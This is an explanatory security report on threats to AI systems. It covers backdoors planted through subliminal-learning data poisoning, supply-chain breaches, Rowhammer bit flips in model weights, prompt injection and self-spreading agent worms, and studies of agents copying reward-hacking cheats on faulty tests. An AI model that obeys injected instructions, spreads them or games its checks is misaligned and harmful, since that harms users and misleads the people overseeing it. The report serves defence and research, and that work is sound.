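A model can pick up traits from the output of another copy of itself even when the output has nothing to do with the trait, an effect called subliminal learning. In one experiment, researchers told Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The resulting 5,000 poisoned lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of Qwen trained on them alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that Qwen had written for other users without the German instruction. A fresh copy trained on the combined lists answered in German to 72% of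 prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German, and using twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German at most 4% of the time.

Their explanation is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous. Michael's name and the number task always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. It mostly attributes German to the task, which is the more prominent of the two, and since nobody asks for number lists in an ordinary chat, the trait doesn't show. The clean lists contain the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model:

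$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here L is the share of the trait that appears when a chat prompt contains the trigger, and n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The value q, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how hard it is in training to tie the trait to the task (a) or to the trigger (c), and c is much larger than a.

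With the values they chose, a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is about 3% for the 5,000 poisoned examples alone, and would still be about 3% for a million. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%. The measured figure was 72%, but they picked the constants to show the shape of the curve, so the agreement is a weak test of the formula. The formula also fails in one case they report. Gemma, a smaller model from Google, learned the backdoor without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned examples.

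The effect also occurs with more harmful behaviour than speaking German. In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed the model gaming the grading of its tasks under an instruction to do so. The clean examples were the model's own normal answers under an ordinary instruction. After training on the poisoned examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned when the gaming instruction was present, compared with 4.3% before any training. When poisoned examples made up 20% of the mixture, the figure was 15.7%. Under the ordinary instruction it stayed around 4%, so a safety test that used only that instruction would have missed the increase.

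Suppose a developer buys data from a new supplier and tests it by training a small trial model on that data alone. The trial model may behave perfectly, and the backdoor may appear only after the developer mixes the data with similar clean data from elsewhere. The attacker may not have to provide this clean data, since developers usually have plenty of it already. The clean data does have to be similar, because when the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instruction data, the German disappeared. In the misalignment experiment, however, one such dataset still raised the rate to 9.7%.

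I would not read this as contradicting the near-constant number of 250 documents.

The models in that study always trained on huge amounts of ordinary text without the trigger, so the contrast was probably there from the start. Clarke and colleagues used only small models, fine-tuned nearly all of them with a lightweight method, and built the poisoned data themselves. It is an open question whether the effect appears when a leading developer trains a model from scratch.

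### How one package reaches many laboratories

Programmers who build AI systems install much of their software from public indexes such as PyPI, the main one for Python. Each package may install others, and many organisations automatically install the newest version. An attacker who can publish a malicious update to a popular package therefore reaches everyone who installs it, without breaking into their systems individually.

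On 24 March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, an open-source package that lets a program send requests to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies in one common format. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* counted 95 million downloads in the preceding month. The attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran as part of its release process. According to GitLab's security advisory *GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76* (2026), the compromised scanner exposed an access token, and two new versions of LiteLLM containing malware then appeared on PyPI. The malware collected login keys and files and sent them to a remote server. LiteLLM was a useful target because organisations often give it their keys to several AI providers.

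VPNCentral's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials after attackers pushed malicious versions* explains that the attackers added the malicious code only to LiteLLM's published packages, so it did not appear in the public source code. Because of a mistake by the attackers, the malware kept launching copies of itself until it crashed a computer at FutureSearch, whose researchers then investigated. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* dates the discovery to 11:48 UTC, 69 minutes after the first upload. The attackers then flooded the public discussion of the problem with automated messages and used a maintainer's hijacked account to close the discussion. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) adds that the malware could spread across clusters run with Kubernetes, software that many companies use to manage their servers.

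Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, and chief technology officer, Jaff, put it at about 40 minutes in *Security Townhall Updates*. In Integrity360's timeline, PyPI blocked the project at 13:38, about three hours after the first upload. The longer figure seems more likely, because a 40-minute window would have closed before FutureSearch noticed anything. At the previous month's average rate, there would have been about 380,000 downloads in three hours. Many of those would have been of older, clean versions, so the number of infected machines was probably much lower.

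Hackers also stole private data from Mercor, a company valued at $10 billion that supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic, and put it up for auction. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #71* includes the theft in a wave of attacks on the AI industry's software, but doesn't trace it to LiteLLM. A person familiar with the matter said Mercor had paid a ransom.

The Mercor incident was a theft, and CAIS reports no altered training data. But the stolen material included internal data that could help someone impersonate the experts Mercor hires. An impostor could then submit poisoned examples as paid work. Researchers who study poisoning worry about this route into late-stage training. In the German experiment, the attack worked with about 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones. A few impostors could plausibly submit that many, though a real supplier's reviewers might catch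 them.

### From stolen keys to a tampered extension

The intrusions at Fireworks AI show how theft can lead to tampering at another company. Fireworks, which runs open AI models for more than 10,000 customers, found on 6 October 2026 that someone was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the intruder first reached keys and tokens that customers had stored for evaluation jobs. Fireworks initially said it had no evidence of access to models or datasets, but in November it reported that the intruder had also reached datasets and incomplete model weights from a limited number of accounts.

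In the second intrusion, on 24 October, the intruder reached Fireworks' research machines through a cloud provider that hosted them and ran an unauthorised workload. Fireworks said this "led to additional customer data impact", as quoted in Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who put the breach at tens of thousands of files. Running the workload amounted to taking over the machines, but none of these accounts describes a model that the intruder altered. Fireworks linked the activity to criminals who steal and resell access to AI models, which gives them more reason to keep a model working than to break it.

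The effects on customers varied. Uber said that someone used the vendor's valid credentials to read drivers' licence data without triggering Uber's alerts. Notion, which makes workplace software, lost chat transcripts from under 1% of its customers' workspaces. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) shows how uncertain the first days were. On 2 November Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small set of data. An investigation found synthetic test data in it and no customer data, but on 6 November Fireworks warned that the intruders might have reached customer data. By then Notion had cut its connection to Fireworks and deleted everything it stored there. It also disabled the feature that had used the data.

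Fireworks also temporarily halted batch processing and customers' uploads and downloads of datasets, according to 杨 (2026) in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a Chinese news report on the November update. Customers lost these services because of the response to the attack, although the attackers had not stopped any services themselves.

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, suffered the most serious consequences. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the attacker obtained a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks and used it to copy records of coding agents' work from a storage area. The key was read-only, so the attacker could not change anything there, but a few of the records contained login credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker used these to get into some of Cursor's internal tools, and found more credentials there.

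On 29 October the attacker used one of these to place altered copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the cache from which Cursor delivers extensions. The copies were available for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users received them. Arghire (2026), in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack*, reported that the extension surveyed the user's computer and tried to open a hidden outbound connection. No flaw in Anthropic's own product made this possible. David cautions that no public statement confirms that the incidents at Uber, Notion and Cursor came from a single intrusion.

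In July 2026, attackers broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. It says the attackers accessed internal datasets and credentials, but it reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. If the attackers had put a backdoor in a popular model, it would have reached everyone who downloaded that model.

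| Incident in 2026 | Known tampering | Known theft or unauthorised access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | Two published versions of the package | Login keys and files from machines that ran them | GitLab |
| Mercor | None | Private data, later auctioned | CAIS |
| Hugging Face, July | None | Internal datasets and credentials | Hugging Face |
| Fireworks, October | None to models; unauthorised workload on its machines | Customer keys, datasets and incomplete weights | David |
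| Cursor, October | Copies of the Claude Code extension | Agent records, archived source code and credentials | Cursor |

### Changed bits in memory

An attacker can also change a model after it has loaded, without touching any file. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in rows of cells packed closely together. Reading one row repeatedly makes charge leak from neighbouring rows, which may eventually turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Researchers have known of this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade.

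Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced Rowhammer bit flips for the first time in the memory of a separate graphics processor, Nvidia's A6000. They caused only eight flips, but one well-placed flip was enough to ruin a model. The models they attacked stored each weight as a 16-bit number, with five bits setting the power of two that multiplies the rest. Changing the highest of those five bits from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the power, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and dominates every calculation that uses it.

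The tests covered five well-known image classifiers. In the most damaging of 50 attempts, a single bit flip cut the best model's accuracy from 80% to under 0.1%, no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. Two of the four flips tested had this effect on every model. The other two hit less important bits, changed a weight by about 6% at most, and made almost no difference to accuracy.

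A classifier that gets nearly everything wrong won't stay in service for long, so this attack is more like an outage than a hidden backdoor. Reloading the weights from a clean file would undo it. The attacker also has to run programs on the same chip as the victim, and the researchers assumed that the chip's error correction was off. They got no bit flips on the A100, a data-centre chip with a different type of memory.

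Error correction stores extra bits that let the chip repair one flipped bit in a small block of memory and detect two. Nvidia recommends it against Rowhammer, and in the 2025 tests it slowed machine learning by 3–10%. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) showed in *GPUThor* that it isn't enough. They found a way to hammer the important rows much harder, and got between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia workstation chips, compared with 16 in the earlier work. With that many flips, some blocks contain two or three at once. On an A6000 with error correction on, the attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one crashed the chip until someone reset it.

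If three bits flip in one block, the chip may "repair" the block to a wrong value and keep running, which can be worse than a crash. Even after detecting a double flip, the chip kept running for about 10 milliseconds, during which programs could use the corrupted data. Lin and colleagues exploited these errors to gain full control of a machine with error correction on. An intruder with that much control could replace a model's weights instead of flipping their bits one at a time. Cloud customers who share workstation chips with strangers are most at risk. A leading developer normally has its training chips to itself, and those chips use other kinds of memory.

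### What the defences miss

A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes completely if even one bit of the file changes. Users can compare hashes to tell whether a download matches the version that somebody checked. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), published after the attack, lists such hashes. But a matching hash doesn't show that the file was sound in the first place. If a model learned a backdoor in training, the hash of its weights will still match on every server. A hash check at loading time also can't catch bits that flip in memory later. A server could repeat the check on the weights in memory, but this would slow it down somewhat.

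Digital signatures also show that a file came from the holder of a particular key. They stop an outsider who swaps files along the way, and a check against Anthropic's original would probably have exposed the false extensions in Cursor's cache. They work less well against someone who has taken over the publisher. The LiteLLM attackers published through the project's real account, and if its release process had signed packages automatically, they might have got valid signatures too. Comparing the published package with the public source code would have revealed the malware, which was only in the package.

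Organisations can also fix the exact versions of everything they install. According to METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, which reproduces LiteLLM's notice, customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were not affected because the image used fixed versions. However, fixing versions also blocks security patches until somebody approves them.

For training data, the closest equivalent is a record of where each example came from and who has handled it. If a supplier turns out to be compromised, the developer can find and remove its examples. The record can't show that an honest supplier's data is harmless, and much of the web has no accountable supplier. Clarke and colleagues point out that a template or tag identifying the source can itself become a trigger if it appears in the training text, so developers should keep the record separate from that text and make the examples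 look alike. They have not tested how well this works. Developers should also test the whole training mixture, since tests on each part can miss a backdoor that only the mixture creates.

Retraining is the last resort. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened the German-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. A developer who doesn't know the trigger has no direct way to check that the backdoor is gone. Training from scratch is more reliable if the developer knows which data to leave out. For a leading model, that could mean paying for the whole training run again, and few companies would do so on suspicion alone.

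### Demonstrations and deployed models

No attacker is known to have made a deployed model dangerous in any of these incidents. The backdoored models and the chips with flipped bits were all in laboratories. Outside the laboratory, attackers tampered with ordinary software and stole data, but no one has reported that they altered a model. That fits the earlier judgement of Bengio and colleagues that nobody had established whether tampering with a model is feasible in practice.

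The absence of a known case is fairly weak evidence that such cases are still rare, because a good backdoor is not noticeable until someone uses the trigger. The LiteLLM malware was discovered because a programming error crashed a computer, but a poisoned model has no comparable visible failure. The attackers' motives are better evidence. Criminals can sell login keys, customer data and computing time within days, whereas a backdoor in a model takes months to reach users and has few obvious buyers. A state that wanted to degrade a rival's AI covertly would have more patience and more reason to hide its success.

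Tampered software may also be the easier way to reach a model. The false Claude Code extension ran on programmers' computers, which also held their source code and login keys. If one of those programmers worked on training an AI model, an attacker connected to the computer might have been able to change the training code or data directly, without guessing which web pages a developer would collect.

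## Hijacked AI agents and attacks that spread between them

The attacker had to break into Cursor before putting a fake Claude Code extension on programmers' computers. Prompt injection does not require a break-in, because the agent that reads the hidden text already has the access the attacker wants.

### How a sentence becomes a command

Suppose the owner of an AI assistant asks it to check for urgent emails. The assistant fetches the messages, and the model receives their text in the same stream as the owner's request. One marketing email contains an attacker's instruction to mark a certain message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An ordinary mail program would only display that instruction. A language model has no firm boundary between text to report and commands to follow, so it has to judge from the wording and context. If it judges wrongly, it uses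 the owner's login to mark the message as read and omits it from the summary. The mail server accepts the change because the request is valid and comes from an authorised user, and the owner misses the deadline.

The example comes from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a public competition the researchers ran in hijacking agents. In another scenario, a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug and the agent inserts a backdoor. The researchers chose harmful actions that resembled the agent's normal work, which makes the actions hard to spot in a log.

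Attackers can plant malicious instructions in many places. For an agent that operates a web browser, OpenAI lists email attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums and any web page. Such an agent can do most of what its user can do in a browser, so a successful injection could make it forward private email, send money or delete files.

### Private data, outside content and the power to act

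An agent that can read private data, take in outside content and send messages is much more dangerous than one with any two of these abilities, because a stranger's email can make it send out the private data. An assistant that reads its owner's files and strangers' emails but can't send anything might write a misleading summary, but it can't leak the files. If it reads strangers' emails and sends replies but has no private data, an attacker can make it send spam. If it has the files and can send them but never reads anything from outside, an attacker can't reach it.

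People often grant the third ability without noticing. An agent that is only allowed to look things up on the web can still send data out by including it in the address of a page it requests. If an agent can act, an attacker also has less need for private data. For example, the first hospital's supply agent could lose the hospital money without reading a confidential file.

### How often injections succeed

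In the competition, 464 people made 271,588 attempts to attack 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer.

Even a 0.5% success rate is not very reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success after about 139 attempts at that rate, and after about 8 at a rate of 8.5%. Successes did accumulate roughly in proportion to attempts for every model. But unlike most real attackers, the contestants could see the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to a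 single turn. Most of the models also ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off, and all are now at least a generation old.

The defender did much better in a less formal test. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, describes a challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his AI assistant and try to make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all of them failed. If the attempts were alike and independent, that puts the true success rate below about 0.05%. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model than any in the competition, with written rules never to reveal credentials, change its own files or run commands because of an email. Protecting one secret with a short list of prohibitions is easier than managing someone's whole inbox.

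Developers have also begun to automate the search for injections. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models, found the earlier ones highly vulnerable, and used the attacks to train GPT-5.6, which it describes as much more robust. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), researchers searched for text that would spread from one assistant to another. They needed 4,002 trial jobs to find text that worked against GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the GPT-5.6 models, and gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost. They don't consider Grok immune, because the search against Luna had looked about as unpromising at a similar stage. These results suggest that training against injections has made them much more expensive to find but has not eliminated them.

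### Morris II and the reproduction number

An injection can spread if it includes an instruction to pass it on. The best-known early demonstration was Morris II, which Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built in 2024 and named after the Morris worm of 1988, one of the first programs to spread by itself across the internet. Morris II targeted email assistants that automatically store incoming mail and look up old messages when drafting new ones. A malicious email contained instructions for the assistant to copy it into the next email it wrote, along with sensitive details from the mailbox. The recipient's assistant stored that email and then repeated the process, without anyone clicking on anything.

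*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a test of a worm that spreads between AI assistants by email. The test used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose emails became public. In one configuration, about one in five of the emails the assistants wrote compromised a new assistant. The test took place in a closed system and showed that such a worm was feasible.

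Whether an outbreak grows depends on its reproduction number R, the average number of new infections that each infection causes. For AI agents, a simple version is

$$R = k \times p \times (1 - q)$$

where k is the number of agents that each one reaches, p is the chance that a message takes hold, and q is the share of messages that a filter stops. With k = 5, p = 0.6 and no filter, R is 3. One infected agent leads to 3 more, then 9, then 27. The outbreak dies out if R is below 1, which here requires 3 × (1 − q) < 1, so the filter must stop more than two thirds of the messages.

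A filter that only just brings R below 1 still allows a fair amount of damage. When R is below 1, an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches an average of 1/(1 − R) agents, including the first. A filter that stops 70% of messages gives an R of 0.9 and an average outbreak of 10 agents. One that stops 90% gives an R of 0.3 and an average outbreak of about 1.4.

The filter also has to improve as agents become better connected. If each agent reached 50 others, the filter would have to stop more than 29 in every 30 messages. For Morris II, with a p of about 0.2, an infected assistant would have to write to more than five others to push R above 1, and a busy office worker might write to that many people in a morning.

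### Spread in simulated groups of agents

*AgentWorm* (2026) measured something close to p, the chance that an infected agent infects another agent it reaches, on five models that run OpenClaw, a popular program for personal AI agents. In 2,250 trials, an infected agent tried to get another agent to adopt a harmful instruction permanently, carry it out and pass it on. All three steps succeeded in 63% of trials, with rates ranging from 40% for the most resistant model to 84% for the least. The researchers assumed that each agent reaches five others, so R, the average number of agents that each infected agent infects, ranges from 2.0 to 4.2.

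These rates were partly the result of letting the infected agent try again. The most resistant model, Kimi-K2.5, was compromised on the first attempt in 22% of trials and within three attempts in 40%. It often refused to run the harmful command but still forwarded the message. Counting every trial in which it forwarded the message, the rate was 55% and R would be about 2.75. A safeguard that blocks only the harmful action would therefore miss many of the agents that spread the message.

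*Share-Borne AI Virus* measured how many others each agent infected, which *AgentWorm* had largely assumed. Its simulated assistants could not contact one another. Each worked for one person, kept a private memory, and read or wrote files that people exchanged in their ordinary work. The attacker planted an instruction in one file. An assistant that read the file might store the instruction in its memory and, days later, write it into an unrelated document. An outside service run by the attacker restored the instruction's full text each time, so rewording by the assistants did not degrade it.

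| Model | Chance that an infected file takes hold when read | Assistants infected, groups of 3–12 | Assistants infected, groups of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69% | 38% | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 76% | 47% | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 85% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 98% | 90–100% |

The groups of 30 started with three infected files and ran for longer, which partly explains their higher figures. Each assistant infected early in these groups went on to infect between 1.3 and 2.1 others. By the formula, a filter that stopped slightly more than half of the infections would have ended even the fastest of these outbreaks, whereas ending one with *AgentWorm*'s average R of about 3.2 would require stopping more than two thirds. The infected files were very persuasive, but the assistants didn't come across them often.

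These results also show three limits of the formula. It uses the same k for every agent, but 53% of the infected assistants infected nobody, and the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the spread. An injection in a rarely used part of an organisation will usually stop spreading, but the same text in a file that everyone opens could reach most of the staff. The formula also assumes there are always more assistants to infect. In the simulations, R fell below 1 as uninfected assistants ran out, and the number of infections grew roughly linearly instead of exponentially. Finally, the formula leaves out time, although one infected file stayed in circulation for 41 steps of the simulation and accounted for 22 of the 30 infections in its run.

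The value of p can also change from one agent to the next. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had agents pass on ideologies in conversation. A message about AI supremacy took hold in Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not in Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones. In long chains of agents, some messages survived by losing their content. A call for AI rights turned into a request that each agent treat the next as real, and it kept spreading just as well. Papadopoulos and colleagues judge the risk "real but currently limited".

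The share q is probably the least stable of the three numbers. If an attacker can first test messages against the filter and release only one that gets through, q is close to zero for that message, however well the filter does on average.

Self-copying injections have also emerged without anyone trying to build a worm. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, OpenAI reported that injections copied themselves into email, files and Slack messages while it was training its models against attacks, though they affected only simulated tools.

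*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a different danger, a worm whose victims need not use AI. The worm uses a language model to work out a separate attack for each computer. In a contained test network, it copied itself to an average of about 20 machines in seven days. When it captured a machine with a suitable chip, it installed its own copy of the model there so that it would not depend on an AI company that could cut off its access.

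### Cheating that spreads without an attacker

Bad behaviour can spread among agents even when nobody has sent them a malicious instruction. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. The agents were given programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. They were told not to cheat, for instance by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

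Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that could see one another's submissions, 94% of agents cheated once they had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Rejecting cheats helped but did not stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid offers two explanations, which could both be true: the "accepted" label acts as permission, and the cheat itself shows agents how to pass a test that no honest solution can.

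Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. These results came from one programming problem, and on a second problem every agent followed the rule.

The spread of cheating is also less like an infection than the spread of a worm is, because some agents evidently found the cheat by themselves. Each network began with one planted cheater, whose six neighbours made up about 3% of the agents under study, so contact with that cheater can't explain why 11% cheated in the first round. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail led 14% of agents to cheat.

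Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and most used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The effect of an accepted cheat still appeared in every OpenAI model tested and in two open-weight models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. This result may not hold for other tasks or other Claude models. In an experiment by Hu and colleagues that Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

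These results suggest that an attacker might be able to set a bad example for the whole team with a single piece of bad work that passes an automatic check. A filter for hidden instructions would miss this work because it would contain no instructions.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, called it the biggest hack in cryptocurrency history and attributed it to North Koreans. According to the company's account of 3 November, summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the operation began in June. The hackers used a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement to get into two engineers' computers, and eventually drained the money through a third engineer's computer.

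On 20 October, more than a week before the theft, the attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help reach two more engineers' computers. Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, told the newspaper that "the new thing here is not that the attacker had AI", but that the victim did. He described the rest of the attack as conventional, including a poisoned package manager (similar to the LiteLLM attack), a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software, none of which needed an AI model.

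Segal's company sells a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, so he has some commercial stake in how people see fake interviews, but playing down the role of AI wouldn't obviously help him sell it. His account also fits the order of events, since the hackers were inside the company well before they touched the AI tool. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blamed employees' "vibe coding", or letting AI write their programs, which gives AI a much larger role than Segal does.

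The Jerusalem Post does not say how the hackers got the tool to work for them. They may have used prompt injection, or they may simply have given it orders from an engineer's account. Either way, they could use the tool's access. Cabral (2026) reported in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that Binance afterwards rebuilt systems and cancelled credentials connected with the affected engineers. This is the normal response to stolen keys, and it also suits an AI tool because the tool can do only what its credentials allow.

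### Permissions, separation and approval

Narrow permissions limit the damage even when an injection succeeds. The simplest approach is to remove one of the three abilities that are dangerous together. If an agent may contact only an approved list of websites, for example, it can't send files to a stranger's server. The same list would have blocked the outside service that kept the text intact in *Share-Borne AI Virus*. Assistants could still have passed on the instruction in their own words, though a text tends to decay when each assistant rewords it. The drawback is that the agent can't visit a new supplier's website until somebody adds it to the list. OpenClaw comes with web access turned on and no such list, presumably because most users want an assistant that works straight away.

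The limit is also more secure if software enforces it than if the model is only told to follow it. Irarrázaval's assistant had written rules that held through 6,000 attempts, but a sufficiently clever email might still have caused the model to break them. An email cannot make a model run commands if the software around it provides no way to run them.

A more ambitious defence separates data from commands. OpenAI trains its models to distinguish instructions they should trust from those they shouldn't, but still calls robustness to such attacks a hard, open problem. Developers can make the separation stricter by splitting the agent into two models. One plans the work and sees only the owner's request. The other reads the outside material but has no tools, and may return only specific items such as a date or an amount. A malicious email can then supply a wrong date but can't add a step to the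 plan. This works well for extracting details from invoices, but badly for a request like "deal with whatever my landlord is asking for", because the plan has to depend on what the email says.

Screening what an agent stores in its memory is a milder form of separation. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested this with a standard classifier that checked whether an instruction seemed to come from someone other than the user. The classifier caught every infected memory from the main attack, but also flagged 4 of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions. If that rate held, an assistant that saved 30 such harmless notes a week would wrongly discard or query about five of them. The sample is small, and an attacker who knew about the classifier would write the text differently.

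Warnings take even fewer resources. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a short warning in an agent's standing instructions made it almost immune to the self-spreading ideas they tested. In Vaid's teams, a warning's effect depended heavily on its timing. After an honest teammate gave a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. Vaid recommends that a team's software accept work only after it passes hidden tests, so that a warning has time to arrive first.

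Human approval is the most familiar safeguard, but its effectiveness is the hardest to measure. The hijacking competition and the simulated outbreaks had no human approver, so they provide no data on how often people catch bad actions. The time approval takes is easier to estimate. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and a person spends 15 seconds on each, approval takes 50 minutes. Limiting it to payments, new recipients and changes to permissions might leave ten actions, which would take two and a half minutes. The shorter list is probably also safer, because few people read the two-hundredth request carefully. The approver should see the action itself, with the real recipient and amount, since a hijacked agent's summary may leave out the most important details.

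Layers of defence help most when they fail on different messages. In the worked example, two filters that each independently stop half of the messages would together stop three quarters and reduce R from 3 to 0.75. If both filters miss the same messages, the second adds nothing and R falls only to 1.5. This may well happen when both filters are built on the same model.

### Why a takeover is worse than a stoppage

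An attacker who controls an agent can usually shut it down, so a hijacking can do all the harm of an outage, plus any other harm the agent's access allows. People notice an outage and switch to a fallback if they have one. If a hijacked agent keeps answering, they don't notice the problem, so even a good fallback goes unused.

When the owner does find out, restarting the agent is not enough. In *AgentWorm*'s tests, the harmful instruction was still there after five restarts in every trial. Wiping the memory may not end an outbreak either, because the agent can pick up the instruction again from a file that it or another agent wrote earlier. Somebody also has to check what the agent sent, paid, deleted and wrote since the takeover, without relying on the agent's own account.

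A three-day outage left the first hospital's wards short of supplies, but the staff knew why. A hijacked agent could cause the same shortage by cancelling orders, while reporting normal stock levels and sending the attacker the money for replacements.

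## Vehicles, robots and drones that lose their connection

A driverless taxi that loses its connection in traffic has only seconds to respond, whereas hospital staff whose supply agent goes offline usually have hours or days to find another way to order. The taxi may also block the road wherever it stops. Machines that move can injure people, so hijacking one is more dangerous than hijacking an agent that only sends emails.

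### What the machine gets from the network

A robotaxi, or driverless taxi, steers and brakes with its own computers. At 50 km/h it covers about 14 metres a second, so if a remote driver's video arrived half a second late, the car would already be 7 metres ahead of where the video showed it. The operating company uses the network for less urgent tasks, such as assigning passengers, updating maps and software, and letting staff advise the car when its software can't determine what to do. A day without map updates makes little difference, but a car that can't reach those staff may get stuck at the first junction its software can't handle.

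Positioning also depends on outside signals. Satellites give a car its rough location. Many cars then refine it by using lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, to match the shapes around them to a stored map.

Other machines rely on their connections for different tasks. A pilot usually steers a small attack drone for the whole flight, watching its video over a radio link. A humanoid robot balances by itself but may take its orders from a phone app, a handheld controller or a language model on a distant server.

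### Where it is safe to stop

A minimal-risk condition is the state an automated vehicle should reach when it can't safely finish its trip, ideally parked out of traffic. Caixin Global's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) describes draft rules for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but may ask a human to take over. If the human doesn't respond, the car has to carry out a "minimal risk strategy", which can include moving out of the way of traffic and stopping.

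Pulling over is harder than stopping. The car has to find the edge of the road, change lanes and judge gaps, perhaps using the parts that have just failed. If it can't, it may brake where it is. Rules can miss this difference. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment from the engineering standards body on a draft United Nations rule, pointed out that manufacturers would have to report a car that failed to reach a stable, stopped condition, but not one that stopped in an unsafe place. The draft also didn't define an unsafe place.

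Some machines cannot stop safely. A quadcopter can hover until its battery runs down, but a fixed-wing aircraft must keep moving to stay up. Designers often program drones to fly home when they lose their link, but this works only if the drone can still determine its position. A two-legged robot falls over when its motors lose power. A factory arm can have brakes that lock its joints when the power fails, but a suction gripper will drop its load unless it has a reserve supply.

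Designers also tend to plan for one vehicle at a time. Other drivers can steer around a single stopped taxi, but a hundred stopping in the same hour can close a city's main roads.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025) reports that the outage began at around 1:09 p.m. and affected about 130,000 customers. Traffic lights went dark, and robotaxis belonging to Waymo, a sister company of Google, began stopping in the streets.

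According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a junction with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request human confirmation that it is safe to go. On one day, they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, and so many cars requested confirmation at once that the requests piled up and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

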